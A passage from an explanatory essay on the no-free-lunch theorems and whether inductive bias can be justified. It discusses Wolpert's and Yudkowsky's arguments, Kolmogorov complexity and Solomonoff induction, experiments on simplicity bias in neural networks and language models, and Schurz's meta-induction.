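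The search theorem does not apply because the champion's score depends on opponents' replies that may never have come up in training. Two methods can get equally good payoffs in training and still reveal different amounts about the worst case. For example, testing one strategy thoroughly can establish a guarantee about its worst case, which is impossible when many strategies are tested only once each.

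Wolpert and Macready also derive formulas for larger games with payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1. With ten strategies, ten replies to each and ten training games, the average guaranteed payoff is about 0.123 for a method that tests every reply to one strategy, 0.100 for a method that tests each strategy once, and 0.091 without training. In their simulations, the first method did at least as well as the second on more than 60 percent of payoff tables, but not on all of them. In their introduction, they call some self-play algorithms superior "for all problems", which is more than this comparison supports.

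Wolpert and Macready argue that the no-free-lunch theorems still hold for typical biological coevolution, where species adapt to one another but nobody selects a champion for a later contest. They assume that populations never return to an earlier combination of strategies, which they consider a reasonable approximation.

### Yudkowsky's special-case argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, on the technical explanation website Arbital, that such theorems usually don't apply to real situations. He grants that no action gains you money in every universe, because for every universe in which an action gains you $5, there is another in which it loses you $5. But we live in a "low-entropy universe", which is far more ordered than one with randomly placed atoms. In the reply to Chollet, MIRI similarly accepts that people would do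 badly in a universe where the future had no compactly describable relation to the past, but considers this irrelevant to what AI could do in ours.

Yudkowsky compares this with other results showing that a general problem is hard or impossible to solve. Finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary protein is, roughly speaking, NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the protein's size. Organisms use proteins that fold reliably, and some of these never reach their lowest-energy shape. Similarly, no procedure can determine for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, but engineers can choose programs that do stop, or set a time limit.

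He adds that some impossibility results do constrain us, such as the second law of thermodynamics, which he regards as a kind of no-free-lunch theorem. It rules out perpetual motion in our universe, at least according to the standard model of physics. An engineer can avoid the hard proteins, but cannot build an engine out of matter to which the second law doesn't apply. So before dismissing a theorem because the real world is special, one has to check that the world is special in a way that violates that theorem's assumptions.

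For search and prediction, the check usually gives the result Yudkowsky expects, as the ovens and road maps illustrate. But order alone does not favour the methods people use. A sequence that alternates between heads and tails is perfectly ordered, yet someone who always predicts that the last result will repeat will be wrong every time after the first flip. The special-case argument therefore works only if the world has the kind of order our methods exploit. Much of the debate about which kind that is concerns simplicity.

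### Wolpert's "as many priors" reply

Wolpert answers such arguments with the version of the theorem that averages over priors. Loosely speaking, method A beats method B under as many priors as B beats A. He therefore holds that showing that the real distribution is non-uniform establishes nothing about which method to use.

In Yudkowsky's example, an action gains $5 in one possible universe and loses $5 in another. If p is the probability that we are in the first, the action is worth 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5 dollars on average. It gains $3 at p = 0.8 and loses $3 at p = 0.2. For every prior p that favours acting, the prior 1 − p counts against it by the same amount. Knowing only that p is not ½ is therefore no reason to act, because we also need to know whether p is above or below ½.

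Wolpert extends the point to scientific practice. In his example, Professor Smith's search methods have usually beaten those of Professor Jones, who has only ever used random search. The theorem implies that Jones starts to win in as many possible universes as Smith stays ahead. Without some assumption about which universes are likely, Smith's record gives no reason to expect Smith to keep winning.

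The phrase "as many" depends on how we measure the values of p, since there are infinitely many of them. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of the priors favour acting. If instead p = q² and q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 29 percent do. Spreading p evenly is appealing because it treats gain and loss alike, but the dispute is about whether to treat them alike.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also object to where Wolpert puts the burden of proof. He asks the users of an algorithm to show that the true prior favours it. They answer that Wolpert has to justify his own weighting, and they question what a probability distribution over possible worlds would mean. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, there is no special reason to consider the uniform distribution the rational one. If they are physical chances, Wolpert has to explain what process generates worlds.

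These objections undermine the claim that all methods are equally good before any evidence comes in, but "my method is better" still doesn't follow from "the world is not uniform". *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) accepts that the theorems don't apply under reasonable assumptions, but argues that someone still has to choose those assumptions before any inference starts, and that a formal procedure for choosing them only moves the problem.

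Wolpert's symmetry, however, concerns whether methods can be justified, not how well they perform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that Wolpert himself attributes the real-world success of some algorithms to a non-uniform distribution of problems. McDermott adds that a method's performance doesn't depend on whether its user can explain it. A hill-climber benefits from locality even if nobody has measured it. Yudkowsky's claim that the theorems place little practical limit on an agent in our world is therefore compatible with Wolpert's claim that nobody could have derived this from mathematics alone.

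McDermott tries to supply the missing justification with the *anthropic principle*, according to which observers can only find themselves in a universe that allows observers to exist. Organisms act on implicit predictions about their surroundings, and they could not have evolved if those predictions had been systematically wrong. Our existence is therefore a reason to expect structure that creatures like us can exploit. This favours one side of Wolpert's symmetry, but only for the past. A universe that was regular until this morning and is irregular from now on would also contain observers, so the principle does not rule out a universe in which Jones starts to win tomorrow.

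## Escaping the theorems by preferring simple patterns

Yudkowsky's special-case argument works only if the world is orderly. In the most developed account of that order, the world's patterns are simple, meaning that short computer programs can generate them. A learner that expects such patterns still has an inductive bias, but a much wider one than the baker's, because it covers every regularity that a program can express.

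### The length of the shortest program

A string of a million ones has a very short description, "one million ones". A record of a million coin flips probably has no description much shorter than the record itself. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, use this contrast to introduce *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The 18-character Python program print("1"*1000000) produces the million ones. At 8 bits per character, the program is 144 bits long, so the string's complexity in Python, written K, is at most 144. The first million binary digits of pi look as disorderly as coin flips, but a short program computes them, so their complexity is low too.

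The *reference machine* is the universal computer whose programs we measure, which here is Python. Switching machines changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, because any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator. If a translator from Python takes 10,000 bits on some other machine, a string's complexity on that machine is at most 10,000 bits more than in Python. That is one percent of the length of a million-bit string, but 500 times the length of a 20-bit one. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that for any two fixed machines, the difference per symbol shrinks to zero as the string grows, but for any fixed string, we can find two machines that give it complexities as far apart as we like.

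Someone also has to encode an object as bits before a program can produce it. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) makes this point about models that use Kolmogorov complexity to predict what people find simple. The choice of encoding strongly affects these models' predictions.

No program can compute K for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But that program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. In practice, researchers use compression to find upper limits on K. If a file compresses to one megabyte, its complexity is at most one megabyte plus the length of the decompression program.

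### Why a uniform average is mostly an average over noise

Hardly any strings are compressible. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and the number of programs shorter than n − k bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1.

Each program produces at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be produced by a program more than k bits shorter than itself. Fewer than one in 1,024 can be compressed by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in 10³⁰¹⁰ million-bit strings can be compressed by more than one percent.

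A rule that gives one of two labels to each of n inputs can be written as a string of n bits, so the same count applies to prediction problems. Someone who weights all labellings of a million inputs equally is in effect almost certain that the labels contain no pattern that would shorten their description by even one percent, though she may mean only to express ignorance.

Compressibility and learnability are closely related, because a good classifier can be used to compress labels. Storing a million two-valued labels directly can take a million bits, but we can instead store a classifier and a list of corrections. If the classifier is right 90 percent of the time, an efficient code for the corrections takes about 469,000 bits. The labels are therefore compressible if the classifier takes much less than the remaining 531,000 bits. Almost no uniformly drawn labels are compressible, and Goldblum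 and colleagues use this reasoning to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. They show that, with high probability, no classifier that is small compared with a uniformly drawn data set can fit its labels appreciably better than a random guess.

### What it costs to hedge

A learner that doesn't know which pattern to expect can combine many predictors, or "experts". Each expert gives a probability for the next outcome. Its loss is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The loss is zero if p is 1, one bit if p is ½ and two bits if p is ¼. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, an expert's total loss is log₂(1/P), where P is the probability it gave to the whole sequence.

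A *mixture* gives each expert i a positive weight wᵢ, with weights that add up to at most 1, and assigns the whole sequence the probability

M = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + …

No term in this sum is negative, so M is at least wᵢPᵢ for every expert. Taking logarithms gives

log₂(1/M) ≤ log₂(1/Pᵢ) + log₂(1/wᵢ).

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the expert's. *Regret* is how much worse a learner does than a given competitor on the same data, so the mixture's regret relative to an expert of weight w is at most log₂(1/w). With a thousand equally weighted experts, this limit is just under ten bits. It applies to the total regret, however long the sequence is.

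Suppose one of the thousand experts always gives probability 1 to the outcome that then occurs, and the other 999 always give it probability ½. At first the mixture gives the correct outcome a probability of only 0.5005. After each outcome, the mixture multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave the outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The good expert has about 51 percent of the weight after ten outcomes and 99.9 percent after twenty. The mixture's total loss approaches 9.97 bits from below.

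None of this contradicts the no-free-lunch theorems. The bound holds for every sequence, including patternless ones, but it only limits the mixture's loss relative to its experts' losses. If the outcomes are fair coin flips, the mixture and every expert lose at least one bit per flip on average.

### Solomonoff induction

*Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a weighted mixture of all programs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes its experts as all the computable environments. A program of L bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. Since log₂(1/2⁻ᴸ) = L, the regret relative to any predictor is at most the length of its program in bits.

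If the reference machine has a 150-bit program that predicts ones forever, the learner's total loss on a million ones is at most 150 bits. This bound also limits the number of mistakes. If the learner always guesses the outcome it considers more probable, then whenever it is wrong, it had given the actual outcome a probability of at most ½, which adds at least one bit to the loss. So it makes at most 150 mistakes in a million guesses. For a pattern that takes 10,000 bits to describe, it makes at most 10,000 mistakes.

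Sterkenburg stresses that this guarantee comes from giving every program some positive weight, and doubts that the preference for short programs adds anything to it. Any other positive weights would give a guarantee of the same form with different constants. Since there are infinitely many programs, the weights cannot all be equal. Some patterns must therefore be harder to learn than others, and a preference for short programs determines which ones.

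These penalties can be large in practice. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the bound is weak compared with specialized methods that use background information, because a program written from scratch would have to contain all that information. They propose a reference machine with access to everything the learner already knows, so that a program can, for example, refer to *Hamlet* instead of including its full text.

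Solomonoff induction is also impossible to carry out, because some programs run forever without producing another symbol and no general procedure can identify them. No algorithm can offer the same guarantee, as Sterkenburg shows with a version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next outcome to which the predictor gives a probability of at most ½. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every outcome, however long it learns.

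The program that generates this sequence needs little more than the predictor's own code, so every practical learner fails on some pattern hardly more complex than the learner. This is a worst-case result like the one for classification, but the worst case here is a highly regular sequence.

### One bias for all compressible classification problems

In Solomonoff induction the learner finds out after every guess whether it was right. A classifier usually gets a set of labelled examples and then labels everything else without further feedback. A limit on the total number of mistakes is less useful for a classifier, since it leaves open when the mistakes will happen. Lattimore and Hutter therefore analyse a learner that finds the simplest labelling of *all* the inputs that agrees with the examples, and uses it to label the rest.

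They prove that this learner does well on every problem with a sufficiently compressible labelling. When the examples are a small share of the inputs and the inputs are easy to describe, the share of errors on the remaining inputs is at most about

2K / m,

where K is the complexity of the true labelling given the inputs, and m is the number of examples. Suppose there are a million inputs, 100,000 of them labelled, and the true rule takes 500 bits. The limit is then about one percent. The full formula also contains constants that Lattimore and Hutter put at around 100 to 500 bits each, which could roughly double it. For a patternless labelling K is about a million bits, so the limit is far above 100 percent and guarantees nothing.

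The proof relies on the training examples being selected at random. Suppose the learner's labelling disagreed with the true one on many inputs. Those inputs must all lie outside the training set, because the two labellings agree on every example. Anyone who had both labellings could therefore rule those inputs out and use this to shorten the description of which inputs were selected. Both labellings have short descriptions, so including them would add little to the length. But a random selection has no such shorter description, so the labellings can disagree on only a few inputs.

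If the training examples aren't selected randomly, the learner can fail on very simple problems. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits, and the label is the first bit. If the learner trains on the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest labelling that fits them probably labels every string 0, which is wrong for all eight remaining strings.

The theorem also assumes a finite set of inputs and a fixed, noise-free rule, although Lattimore and Hutter expect the approach to extend to noisy labels. They do not extend it to search, which they consider more complicated because the searcher's choices affect what it observes. The learner is incomputable because finding the simplest labelling would require computing the complexity of labellings.

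Lattimore and Hutter call the bias universal because it does not favour one type of structured problem over another. However, the choice of reference machine can still introduce such a preference. They acknowledge that this choice can matter a lot for small problems like the one with sixteen strings, but expect it to stop mattering for "natural" machines when there are more than about a thousand inputs.

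The theorem is compatible with the worst-case result that every learner does badly on some labelling. For this learner, when examples are selected at random, the bad labellings must be complex relative to the number of examples. The theorem is also much stronger than what averaging over a different prior gives. Lattimore and Hutter show that if problems come from Solomonoff's prior instead of the uniform one, some algorithm has an expected error below one half when all but a few inputs are labelled, but they call this result "extremely weak".

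### How compressible real data are

Preferring simple patterns helps a practical learner only if real problems are compressible and the learner prefers the kind of simplicity they have. We can't settle whether either condition holds with mathematics, but Goldblum and colleagues collected evidence on both in 2023.

They used the standard program bzip2 to compress a large set of Amazon reviews and LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. The reviews compressed to 393.2 megabytes, compared with 836.7 megabytes after random shuffling. The speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes, compared with 9.69 gigabytes after shuffling. A file can be compressible merely because its format wastes space, so the comparison with shuffled data is needed to show how much the order of the data contributes. Keeping the original order made the compressed reviews less than half as large, but the compressed speech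 only about 14 percent smaller. If the data had come from a uniform distribution, the chance of compressing the reviews this far would have been below 1 in 10¹²⁹²⁹¹³⁹⁸⁷.

Labels were compressible as well. Goldblum and colleagues trained small networks on tables of data, balanced so that every label was equally common, and used the networks to compress the labels. For most tables, the compressed network and the corrections to its predictions took much less space than the plain list of labels. The same was true of two standard collections of small photographs.

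They then gave tables to a network designed for images. Convolutional networks, the type they used, look for local patterns that can appear anywhere in a picture. The tables included records of airline delays and of clicks on advertisements. Each column became one pixel, so being neighbours meant nothing. The networks still performed well on new rows. To explain this, Goldblum and colleagues use a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. With 99 percent confidence, the gap is at most

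√((K ln 2 + ln 100) / 2n)

for a model with a description of K bits and n training examples. A network that compresses to 1,000 bits and has 100,000 examples would do at most about 6 percentage points worse on new data. In the experiments, limits of this kind accounted for most of the networks' performance.

The bound doesn't guarantee a low training error, which depends on the data. The result also doesn't imply that image networks are a good choice for learning from tables. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) cites work on simplicity bias which argues that ReLU networks, a very common type, are near-optimal for classifying images but inadequate for tasks such as learning from tables. A bias can be broad enough to beat chance in an unfamiliar domain and still perform worse there than a more suitable bias.

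Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether one learner could replace two specialized ones. GoogLeNet, a small image network, correctly classified 93.8 percent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a small data set, and 69.8 percent in the much larger ImageNet. A larger network, ViT-B/16, scored 72.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and 81.1 percent on ImageNet. A combination of the two that penalized reliance on the larger network scored 93.9 and 81.1 percent, matching the better network on each data set. On a third data set, CIFAR-100, the combination scored 72.0 percent, about three points below GoogLeNet alone. These results are evidence against the common inference that the theorems require people to pick a new learner by hand for each problem.

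### Language models before and after training

The same researchers tested whether language models from 2019 and 2020 prefer simple sequences. For GPT-3, they generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, much as in Solomonoff's prior, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more than the smallest version did.

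GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text. To check whether the network's design contributes to it, Goldblum and colleagues generated sequences of 100 binary symbols with GPT-2 models, some trained and some with random weights. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so a constant sequence has a complexity of 1.

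| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, smallest tested | 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest tested | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, large | 46.34 |

Each average comes from 100,000 sequences, so even the small difference for the untrained model is statistically clear. But that difference is only 0.36, and about four constant sequences per thousand would be enough to produce it. By this measure, nearly all of GPT-2's preference for simplicity came from training on text. The untrained preference is easier to see for particular short sequences. Among ten-symbol sequences, untrained models produced the simplest ones far more often than complex ones.

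### Weakening a network's bias

Earlier work had found evidence of a built-in bias in other networks. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) gave random weights to a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Every function it produced with high probability had low complexity. The experiment did not show whether this bias was why such networks learn well or merely accompanied some other helpful property.

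In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) addressed this by changing the strength of the bias. They used functions that give a yes-or-no output for each of the 128 combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits. They estimated a function's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is low for strings with many repeated parts. For one type of network, widening the spread of the initial random weights weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained such networks on 64 of the combinations until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64.

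About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 training labels, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test. Networks with a strong bias toward simple functions did well when the target function was simple, and those with a weaker bias did significantly worse. They all did badly on very complex targets. Mingard and colleagues note that all three learners would do equally badly on average across every possible target.

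A fairly small change in the bias has a large effect because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If the probability of each one falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found approximately this balance in the strongly biased networks. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), a network is about a million (2²⁰) times more likely to produce a function of complexity 120 than one of complexity 20. In the network with the weakest bias, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but the network mostly produced complex ones.

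Larger networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs behaved similarly. More spread in the initial weights led to more errors on new images, and the difference shrank when the researchers made the target more complex by corrupting some of the labels. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success. However, it does not fully isolate the effect of simplicity, because the wider spread also moves the network into what physicists call a chaotic regime, where small changes in the input tend to produce large changes in the output. Mingard and colleagues also limit their explanation to why large networks generalize at all. They expect much of the recent progress in large language models to come from other biases, which arise during training.

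A theorem from 2026 suggests that training could favour short programs through weight decay, a common technique that keeps pushing a network's weights towards zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers networks that apply the same block of computation repeatedly and store each weight with limited precision. If the shortest program for a function is K bits long, the smallest total weight, suitably measured, with which such a network can compute the function approaches K / log₂ K as K grows. Functions with shorter programs therefore tend to need less total weight. For a function with a complexity of a million bits, the minimum is about 50,000 units.

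The theorem concerns the best possible network, which training may not find. Musat's preliminary analysis also suggests that ordinary random weights do not reproduce Solomonoff's prior over functions. This is a reason not to treat the 2⁻ᴷ in Mingard and colleagues' work as the universal prior, though it does not contradict their results, which came from small networks and a rough measure of complexity.

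### Simple for a network, simple for a computer

The parity problem shows that the two kinds of simplicity differ. The task is to determine whether a binary string contains an odd number of ones. A few lines of code can do this for strings of any length, so Solomonoff induction would learn it quickly. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, struggle with it. According to *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), they favour functions with low *sensitivity*, where changing one input rarely changes the output. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, since changing any bit reverses the answer.

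A stronger preference for simplicity isn't always better. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes experiments on parity and similar functions in which Transformers were so biased toward simplicity that researchers could construct noisy data sets from which the models failed to learn. Low sensitivity also doesn't fully describe this bias. In GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa, the output depends mostly on a small subset of the inputs, and according to *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, average sensitivity doesn't fully explain this.

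Different network designs share some preferences. *Cognitive Thermometers* measured how easily networks learn various meanings, and found the same order of difficulty for Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one step at a time. The order is therefore less likely to reflect the quirks of one design, though both kinds of network may still share a bias that other learners lack.

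Sterkenburg objects to citing such findings as evidence that Solomonoff induction is an ideal that networks approximate. Any predictor a computer can run counts as an approximation of it under some choice of reference machine and limit on computation. He finds the results of Mingard and colleagues interesting because they identify a particular bias that resembles a particular compression method. The useful next step is to find out which data suit that bias.

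*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* finds a related gap in explanations of why networks generalize. Classical learning theory proves that simplicity helps when it means choosing from a small *class* of models. Newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the *individual* model that training finds, without a comparable proof. The bound that Goldblum and colleagues use does apply to individual models, but it holds for any prior fixed before seeing the data, including one that favours long programs. It is useful only when models with high prior probability also fit the data.

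So the success of neural networks depends on a match between their bias and the problems people give them. The experiments show that this match exists for many kinds of text, images, sound and tables, although researchers may be more likely to publish and reuse data sets from which something can be learned. The experiments do not explain why. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that the match may not extend to all data sets, since no mathematical proof can establish how real-world data are distributed.

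## Whether experience can justify an inductive bias

We cannot deduce from mathematics which patterns real data have, but it seems we can find out from experience. The baker takes small steps because small steps have led to good bread before. Engineers choose a network design because it did well on earlier problems, and evolution presumably favoured animals whose expectations kept them alive. On this view, we don't have to prove that an inductive bias is right, because we can learn which ones work.

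### Learning which bias to use

However, finding out which bias works is itself a learning problem, and Ebtekar and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem for it. Suppose there are N problems, each with a function from n inputs to k possible values, and a learner discovers the complete function for each of the first m problems. There are then k^((N−m)n) possibilities for the remaining functions, and each of the kⁿ possible functions comes next in equally many of them. To prove this, we number the possible functions. The list of problems then becomes a single function, from a problem's place in the list to the number of its function, and the usual count applies.

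For example, suppose each problem has a rule that turns whole numbers from 0 to 18 into numbers in the same range. Even if the rule was f(x) = x in the first thousand problems, the next problem can have any of 19¹⁹ rules, about 2 × 10²⁴, and each rule comes next in equally many of the possible continuations. The same holds for evidence that real data are compressible. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the findings of Goldblum and colleagues, but point out that an argument from past success again raises the question of why past success should continue.

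A toy model shows that evolution does not avoid the problem. Each creature in an infinite population has a fixed rule that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day brings a new number, and a creature survives only if its rule leaves that number unchanged. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If all rules are equally common at the start, one creature in 19 survives each day, which leaves one in 6,859 after three days. Although the remaining creatures' rules all worked on the first three numbers, only one in 19 of them survives the fourth day. Selection changes the population exactly as Bayes' rule updates a prior, and under a uniform prior over rules, past numbers give no information about how a surviving rule will treat a new one.

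Experience can turn a slight inductive bias into a strong one, but it has to start with some bias. Suppose that one creature in a million starts with the rule f(x) = x and the others have random rules. Creatures with f(x) = x then make up 0.7 percent of the survivors after three days, 71 percent after five and 98 percent after six. Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution started with such a bias, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, which makes easily computed functions more common. This may explain why animals learn well, but it cannot justify the bias, since our knowledge of early chemistry also comes from induction.

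### Two classes of 361 rules

People often choose a class of rules, such as straight lines, and use the data to pick one. Learning theory favours small classes because a rule from a small class that does well on the training examples will probably do about as well on new ones, whereas a large class may contain a rule that fits the examples by luck.

This advice does not settle the earlier puzzle about where 0 goes when 4, 8 and 11 each go to themselves. With the same wrap-round arithmetic, there are 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Nineteen of them fit the three cases, and each sends 0 to a different number, so this class gives no answer. Of the 19² = 361 rules of the form a₁x + a₀, only f(x) = x fits, and it sends 0 to 0.

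But the rival rule, which multiplies out to x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, also belongs to a class of 361 rules, those of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. It is the only rule in that class that fits the cases, and it sends 0 to 9. In both classes, two cases determine the rule, and a random value for the third case would match it one time in 19. The third case matches in both classes, so their size gives no reason to prefer either.

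Learning theory's guarantee requires choosing the class before seeing the data. The second class may look like cheating because its leading terms come from a rule designed to fit the data, but someone who happened to start with it would have the same guarantee as someone who started with straight lines. Ebtekar and colleagues show that this symmetry is general. Adding one fixed function to every member of a class does not change a standard measure of the class's complexity, so any function belongs to some class that is no more complex than the straight lines. A general preference for low-degree polynomials would not help either, because it works very badly for the rule that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, which most people would consider simple.

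### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that someone has to choose the class of rules, but they argue that learning algorithms can still be justified. The no-free-lunch theorems treat an algorithm as a function of the data alone. Many standard algorithms also need a *model*, such as a class of rules, in which the user states her assumptions. The reasonable standard for such an algorithm is that it does about as well as the model allows.

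One standard algorithm picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. If the class has F rules and the n examples are independent random draws, the expected error is at most

√(ln F / 2n)

above that of the best rule in the class. For 361 rules and 1,000 examples, this is about 5 percentage points. For three examples it is 99 points, which is no help with the puzzle. An algorithm that picks the rule with the *most* errors comes just as close to the worst rule in the class. Similarly, cross-validation approaches the best of its candidate algorithms and anti-cross-validation the worst, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject Wolpert's view that the two are equally justified.

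This is a good reason to use the first algorithm if the assumptions are right. One is that new cases come from the same source as the examples, which already rules out a world that changes tomorrow. The guarantee also doesn't help anyone choose the class. If one person supplies straight lines and another supplies the rival class, both are using the algorithm properly.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume was wrong to look for one principle behind all induction. Every induction needs some assumption, but different inductions can need different ones. The baker relies on facts about ovens, and an astronomer on facts about orbits. Each assumption may rest on an earlier induction with assumptions of its own, which could lead to an endless regress. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds such a regress less troubling than one assumption about the whole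 world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this settles the matter, and they acknowledge that justifying the model soon leads out of machine learning and back to Hume's original problem.

### Failure without a uniform prior

A learner that needed no model would avoid the regress, but *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) shows how much any such learner must fail to predict. The paper considers methods that predict an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time. Its results do not assign probabilities to the sequences, so rejecting the uniform prior does not undermine them.

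Suppose a method learns a sequence if all its predictions are right from some point on. After any finite beginning, exactly one continuation makes every later prediction come true. We can number the finite beginnings 1, 2, 3 and so on, and therefore also the sequences the method learns. No such numbering can cover all infinite sequences, so every method fails on a larger infinity of sequences than it learns.

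A more lenient standard allows errors to continue forever as long as their share shrinks to zero. Each method then learns uncountably many sequences, but Belot proves that they form a *meagre* set, which topologists consider negligibly small. In a game that illustrates this, two players build a sequence by taking turns adding blocks of symbols of any finite length. On each turn, the second player adds symbols that contradict the method's predictions until at least half of the symbols so far are errors. The share of errors therefore can't shrink to zero, whatever the first player does. Belot proves a similar result for computable methods and computable sequences.

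However, every probability distribution over infinite sequences gives probability 1 to some meagre set. With fair coin tosses, for example, the share of heads converges to one half with probability 1, even though the sequences in which this happens form a meagre set. So Belot's results do not rule out that our world produces mostly sequences that some particular method can learn.

### Schurz's contest between methods

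Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, accepts that the past success of induction cannot justify it. He uses the philosopher Wesley Salmon's argument about *counter-induction*, which predicts the opposite of what past experience suggests. Counter-induction has failed so far, so by its own rule it should succeed in future. If induction could be justified by applying its own rule to its record, counter-induction could be justified in the same way.

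Schurz therefore gives up on proving that any method is reliable, and tries to show that one strategy is optimal even in a hostile world. The strategy, *meta-induction*, bases its predictions on those of other methods whose predictions and track records are accessible. Copying whichever method has done best so far is unsafe, because the other methods might be designed to fail as soon as they are copied. Schurz's preferred version predicts a weighted average of their predictions, with weights that grow exponentially with past success. With two methods, a lead of 20 points after 99 rounds gives the leader about 111 times the other's weight.

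If there are m methods and n rounds, and each round's score is between 0 and 1, the average score of meta-induction is at most

1.77 √(ln m / n)

below that of the best method. With ten methods, the limit is 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0085 after 100,000. It holds for every possible sequence of events. The predictions must be able to take intermediate values, such as 0.7, and averaging two predictions must never cost more than the average of their losses.

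Wolpert objects that, averaged over all sequences, meta-induction still does no better than any other method. The guarantee comes from comparing methods on the same sequence, and he argues that standard Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to prefer a method because of such comparisons. He also gives an example in which one algorithm always predicts the more common label in the data and another predicts the less common one. Cross-validation picks one of these algorithms and anti-cross-validation picks the other, so each method is right exactly where the other is wrong. If all labels are the same, anti-cross-validation is always wrong. By the no-free-lunch theorem, anti-cross-validation must then do better than guessing under some other prior, and cross-validation does worse than guessing under that prior. Wolpert concludes that no such method can be sure to succeed whenever some other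 method does.

Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that anti-cross-validation matters only if its predictions are accessible. If they are, meta-induction can include it among its candidate methods and will approach its success rate wherever anti-cross-validation is the best of them. He also observes that the uniform prior gives probability zero to the set of infinite sequences on which meta-induction beats inferior methods, even though that set is uncountable.

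Wolpert is right that meta-induction is not guaranteed to succeed, but Schurz does not claim that it is. If the loss is the distance between prediction and outcome, even someone who weights all sequences equally loses nothing on average by using meta-induction, and it protects her from falling far behind any accessible rival method. How well it predicts still depends on those methods, and if they all predict badly, it will too.

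Schurz needs a second step to justify ordinary induction. Scientific methods have so far done better than clairvoyance and guesswork, so meta-induction recommends continuing to favour them. He considers this argument free of circularity because the case for meta-induction does not depend on its past success. Henderson (2023) argues in *Crossing Levels* that this second step relies on an untenable assumption about approximation. Schurz (2023) agrees that her version of the assumption is too strong, but replies that a much weaker one is enough. Even so, the bound concerns an average over many rounds, so it does not imply that the leading method will be right tomorrow.

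### Preferring what is accessible

Ebtekar and colleagues extend Schurz's idea from a list of methods to all computer programs. They start from a learner's *information vantage point*, which is everything the learner can already consult. For an AI system with a command line and an internet connection, this includes software libraries and public data sets, but not strangers' private files or next year's share prices. A predictor is accessible if a short program can produce it from this information. They propose using Solomonoff induction's mixture of programs and giving every program access to this information.

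Let q be that information, p a rival predictor's program, and x the data. Let L(q) be the total loss on x, in bits, of Solomonoff induction with access to q, and let L(p, q) be the loss it would have had with access to the rival's program as well. The difference,

I = L(q) − L(p, q),

measures how much the rival's program reveals about the data beyond what q does. The theorem is that

L(q) − L(rival) ≤ I + c,

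where c is a constant that does not depend on the data, the rival or q. The proof is short. With access to the rival's program, Solomonoff induction can include its predictions in the mixture, so L(p, q) is at most L(rival) + c. Subtracting both sides from L(q) and rearranging gives the bound.

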